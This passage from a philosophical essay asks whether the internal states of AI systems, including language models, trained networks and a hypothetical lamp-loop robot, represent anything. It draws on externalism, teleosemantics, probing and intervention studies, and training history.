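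The connection does matter if content depends on a system's surroundings, as externalist philosophers believe. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet where another liquid looks and behaves exactly like water. People there who say "water" refer to that liquid, even if they are otherwise just like us. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) applies this tradition from the philosophy of language to AI, which philosophers had mostly approached through the philosophy of mind. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) concludes that if externalism is true, someone who knows everything about an AI system's computations may still not know what its states refer to. For example, the bits in two copies of P on neighbouring loops could concern different lamps. Chalmers suggests that interpreters can either study the system's environment or settle for a description that leaves it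 open, such as "the clear liquid around here" for water.

### Representation for whom

Müller distinguishes three cases using Peter Wallis's example of a rock that hangs from a tree outside a club in Australia, beside a sign explaining that a wet rock means rain and a swinging rock means wind. Any rock carries information that someone could work out, since any rock gets wet when it rains. A thermometer is a representation for the people who made it to show the temperature. A neural pattern might also represent heat on a fingertip because of a function that doesn't depend on anyone's purposes, though Müller leaves open whether such functions exist.

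He is more definite about computers. Classical AI programs contain what programmers call "plans" and "intentions", but the machine would run the same way whatever name they used. The number 20 in a memory register looks like a representation to us, and the connection weights of a neural network don't, but this doesn't affect how either system works. On his view, people can interpret the internal states of both classical programs and Brooks's robots, but those states don't represent anything for the systems themselves.

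This argument works well against the labels given to Q's states, but not against the states' relations to the world. Renaming the states would change nothing in Q, and the good regulator theorem lets an observer read beliefs even into a doorstop. But if someone rewired Q so that the lamp no longer affected it, Q would start beeping in the wrong places, whatever its states were called. Chalmers accordingly treats even a thermostat as having representations in a thin sense that requires no mind. It plausibly represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. For Müller, the bent metal strip inside a thermostat represents the temperature *for us*, because we put it there to measure it, and the strip would seem to lose that function if we used it for something else.

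Learned states are the hardest case for the view that a machine's states represent things only for people. Nobody designed the Sokoban agent's plan, and nobody knew about it until researchers trained probes to find it. Until then, the plan was not a representation for anyone, yet it was already guiding the agent's moves. A defender could say that the plan became a representation when the researchers decoded it, but then whether it was a representation would have nothing to do with how the agent solves puzzles, because the agent solved them the same way before and after.

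### Training as a source of function

Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, are a harder case than robots because many of them receive and produce only text. Williams discusses a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller in which an octopus taps an undersea cable between two English speakers on separate islands. It learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers one speaker convincingly. The octopus has never had contact with coconuts, so it is hard to see how its internal states could refer to coconuts when a message mentions them.

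Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière reply in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that language models can acquire functions that involve the world. According to *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning*, they argue that these functions provide a standard of correctness relative to the things words refer to. The idea extends teleosemantics to training, which keeps the settings that lead to good outputs and changes those that don't, much as natural selection keeps useful traits.

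Williams explains that what counts as a good output depends on the kind of training. In pre-training, the model receives part of a text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. An algorithm adjusts the model's connections when the prediction differs from the actual text. This procedure doesn't penalise a false sentence if it is the most likely continuation, so pre-training gives a model the function of producing probable text. Many chatbots then go through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, judging whether they are helpful and honest. A second network learns to predict these preferences, and its scores guide further training of the chatbot. Williams argues that this stage therefore favours answers for what they mean, including whether they are true.

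Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków but the news hardly spread. A model that still gave "Warsaw" as the capital would succeed at predicting text but fail to answer the question correctly. According to Williams, which description applies depends on how the model was trained.

One difficulty is that the people who rate the answers wouldn't have heard the news either, and would go on preferring "Warsaw". Strictly speaking, feedback favours what raters believe, and the second network only approximates their preferences. Williams could answer that people usually believe Warsaw is the capital because it is, so the facts about capitals help explain which answers training has favoured. This is plausible for capitals, but much less so for subjects on which most raters share a mistake.

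A model's internal states might not refer to the world, even if its task involves the world. Relations among a language model's internal states often resemble relations among things in the world. For example, in a study by Mostafa Abdou and colleagues, the similarities among activity patterns for colour words partly matched the similarities among the colours. But people also use words for similar colours in similar contexts, so a model could succeed by following the statistics of the words, and the resemblance to the colours would be a side effect. Williams therefore looks for evidence that language models exploit such correspondences in their processing and in succeeding at tasks.

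Jack Merullo and colleagues provide some evidence on the processing. They studied models that answer questions about capital cities and found that certain layers add a particular vector to the activity, which turns "Poland" into "Warsaw". When they added the same vector to the activity for other countries, the model often moved towards the right capital, such as Beijing for China. The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases.

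Evidence about success is harder to get. Yida Chen and colleagues trained probes to read a city's latitude and longitude from a model's activity, then shifted the activity away from the correct coordinates. The models became much worse at naming the city's country. Williams notes that these models had only gone through pre-training, so by his account the researchers should have scored how probable an answer was, not whether it was true. They also didn't test whether the models relied on common pairings in text instead of geography. A fuller experiment would adjust the internal arrangement to fit the real capitals better, and separately to fit the most common pairings in text, such as Australia with Sydney. If the model was relying on geography, the first adjustment should help it more. Williams concludes that a text-only model could in principle have states that represent the world, but that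 nobody has yet shown which models do.

### Information, use and the possibility of error

Chalmers finds two ideas in most theories of content. The first, the information condition, is that what a state represents depends on what it carries information about in the relevant circumstances, which may be those of evolution or training. The second, the use condition, is that what a state represents depends on the processing and behaviour it leads to. Neither seems to be enough. Information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and a state's use is often compatible with several contents.

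Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, adds the condition that the state could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property. Chalmers regards this more as a test that any theory of content should pass than as something that determines content. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that together are enough for representation and don't include the possibility of error. The state must carry information about a feature, the system must be able to exploit that information, exploiting it must enable robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state must play a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. A street map of Toronto also carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but it doesn't represent the ink for someone who uses the map only to find their way.

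Researchers usually test for information with a probe, as they did to find the Sokoban agent's plan. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes training a probe as a way to estimate mutual information, which is how much knowing a network's activity reduces uncertainty about some property. The estimate also depends on the probe and the data.

P's bit is simple enough for us to calculate this amount by hand. On normal laps the robot enters all four cells equally often, so the uncertainty about whether it is entering cell 2 is 0.81 bits. When the bit is 0, the answer is certainly no. When it is 1, the robot is equally likely to be entering cell 2 or cell 0, which leaves half a bit of uncertainty on average. The bit therefore carries about 0.31 bits of information about cell 2. It carries exactly as much about the lamp cell, so a probe can't tell us which of the two cells the bit is about. (If the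 researchers reported only accuracy, they might miss the information altogether. The best possible classifier is right 75% of the time, as is one that always answers "not cell 2".)

An intervention shows that P uses the bit in cell 2 but not in the lamp cell. If an experimenter changes the bit from 1 to 0 as the robot enters cell 2, P wrongly stays silent there. The same change as the robot enters the lamp cell has no effect, because P is silent in a lit cell anyway and the lit reading resets the bit.

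Researchers can run the same two tests on trained networks. Chalmers describes an experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello. Probes could read the positions of the pieces from the network's activity, which showed that it contained information about the board. When the researchers changed the activity so that the probes would detect a white piece instead of a black one on a given square, the network made moves that suited a white piece there, which showed that it used this information.

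Harding's third condition requires more than a successful change of behaviour. Harding considers a state incorrect if the rest of the system, using the state in the usual way, treats an input as having a property that the input lacks. In one of Harding's invented examples, BERT, a language model from 2018, wrongly classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A possible explanation is that BERT misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, researchers could check whether a probe classifies the activity for that word as "verb", then alter the activity until the probe classifies it as "noun". If BERT then classified the sentence as grammatical, they would have traced the failure to a naturally occurring error and removed the failure by correcting that error.

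The lamp loop offers a similar test. Suppose a wheel slips and the robot spends two moments in cell 1. The bit is 1 at the second moment, so P beeps in cell 1, stays silent in cell 2 and beeps again in cell 3. If an experimenter resets the bit to 0 at that second moment, P gets the rest of the lap right. This is good evidence that the bit was wrong if P's task is to beep in cell 2. If its task is instead to beep at every second dark reading after the lamp, the bit was correct and the experimenter introduced the error. Harding stipulates the task in advance. Williams prefers to derive it from the system's history, because if the experimenter chose the task, what counts as an error would depend on the experimenter too.

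### Agreement between networks

Machine-learning researchers commonly use "representation" for any internal activity of a network. Harding and Yetman point out that this notion is much less demanding than the one in cognitive science, and Landau and Keren (2026) warn against moving from one to the other without argument. Their main example is the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis", which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. Huh and colleagues measured how similar each network's activity was for different pairs of inputs, then compared these similarities across networks. Larger and more capable networks agreed more, even when some worked with images and others with text. Huh and colleagues suggested that the networks were converging on a model of a single underlying reality.

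Landau and Keren accept that networks may organise information in similar ways, but object that this agreement doesn't solve the disjunction problem, so it doesn't determine what the networks' states are about. Two copies of P would agree perfectly, but this wouldn't help decide what the bit means. To support a stronger claim, researchers would have to identify the states that carry content, show what those states do inside the network, and explain how they contribute to its successes and failures.

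The agreement may also be smaller than it seemed. Landau and Keren report a 2026 study in which Fabian Gröger and colleagues show that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental correlation. When they allowed for this, many of the reported effects disappeared, although some agreement remained at a more local level.

*From the Transformer to a Formal Semantics of Coordinated Transformations* (Giunti and Garavaglia, 2026) develops a formal way to interpret transformers, the type of network behind most language models. In this scheme, a vector refers to an object, and each position in the vector stands for one of the object's properties. The paper distinguishes assigning such interpretations consistently from establishing whether the structures really stand for those things and what would make it so. Its theory addresses only the assignment. A consistent interpretation of a network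 therefore does not prove reference, just as the consistent exchange of cats and cherries did not.

### What P's bit means

When P's bit is 1, it might mean "this is the cell opposite the lamp", "the robot has passed an odd number of dark cells" or "beep now". Each of these readings needs some correction.

The interpretation about dark cells comes closest to describing what the bit consistently corresponds to. The robot has passed one dark cell when it enters cell 2 and three when it enters the lamp cell, and the bit is 1 both times. But after a slip in cell 1, the bit is 1 although the robot hasn't passed any dark cell. In all three cases, the robot has had an odd number of dark *readings* since the last lit one. The bit still corresponds to this on a loop of six cells, and this is plausibly its content on Neander's theory, because the mechanism that sets the bit responds to it. The bit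 would then be wrong only if the mechanism broke down, for example if a stray charge flipped the bit.

"Opposite the lamp" fits theories on which a state's content depends on what its user needs. The user here is the part of P that decides whether to beep. When that part reads a 1 in a dark cell, it succeeds only if the robot is in cell 2. But the bit is also 1 at the lamp. We could say that the bit is harmlessly false there on every lap, that it has no content while nothing uses it, or that its content is the weaker "if this cell is dark, it is opposite the lamp", which is true in both cells. The theories as they stand don't seem to determine which option is right, but on all three the bit is wrong after the slip in cell 1.

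If the bit is an order, it can't mean simply "beep now", because P would fail to follow it at the lamp on every lap. "Beep if it is dark" is a better reading, but it doesn't account for the bit's role in determining the next bit. Millikan's view that a simple state can both describe and direct fits P well.

If Q replaces P, the robot beeps in the same cells, but the interpretations of its states fit differently. On normal laps, Q's state "lamp two steps back" occurs only in cell 2, so the interpretation "opposite the lamp" no longer needs qualification. The interpretation about odd numbers no longer fits, because Q is at "rest" after three dark readings. The table compares the two controllers.

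| View | P's bit is 1 | Q is in "lamp two steps back" | Mistaken after the slip in cell 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neander | Odd number of dark readings since the lamp | Exactly one dark reading since the lamp | No |
| Millikan, Papineau | Opposite the lamp, at least when it is dark | Opposite the lamp | Yes |
| Representation for people | Whatever its users take it to mean | Whatever its users take it to mean | Depends on the users |
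| Hutto and Myin | No content | No content | No |

Replacing one successful controller with another can therefore change what the robot's states mean, even though nobody watching an ordinary lap would notice.

### Trained, written or accidental

The entries for Neander, Millikan and Papineau assume that P has a history of the right kind. Suppose one trainer watches the robot through a camera above the loop and adjusts its rules whenever it beeps outside cell 2 or fails to beep there. A second trainer never looks at the loop and instead uses a program that checks whether each beep came on the second dark reading after a lit one. On normal laps the two trainers make the same adjustments, and both could end up with P. By Williams's reasoning the results still differ, because the first trainer favoured P's rules for producing beeps in cell 2, and the second favoured them for producing beeps at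 a certain place in a series of readings. After the slip, the beep in cell 1 is a failure for the robot trained with the camera and a success for the other. The two histories differ in much the same way as human feedback and pre-training do for a language model.

If a programmer wrote P's rules by hand, its function comes from the programmer's purpose. The bit is then, in Müller's terms, a representation for someone, and people's purposes can conflict. The programmer's notes may describe the bit as a count of dark readings, while the customer bought the robot to beep opposite the lamp. Landau and Keren, following Shea, allow functions to come from design as well as learning, provided that the states reliably guide successful behaviour. If the customer keeps the robot only because it beeps in the right cell, that history also supports reading the bit as "opposite the lamp".

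Suppose finally that P's rules arose by chance, when a fault scrambled another robot's memory. A probe and an intervention would give the same results as before, since both test only what the bit does now. If present information and use are enough for content, then the accidental P has the same content as the others. On theories that require a history, its bit has no content at first, just as Swampman has no beliefs.

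The accidental case is more plausible for neural networks, because their training starts from random settings. In a network as small as P, those settings might happen to solve the task already. The trainer with the camera would then watch lap after lap without changing anything. It isn't clear whether this counts as selection. The trainer didn't produce the rules or choose them after trying others, but would have changed them if the robot had beeped in the wrong cell. If a process can stabilise an outcome just by being ready to correct errors, the bit gradually acquires a content over those laps, although nothing inside the robot changes.
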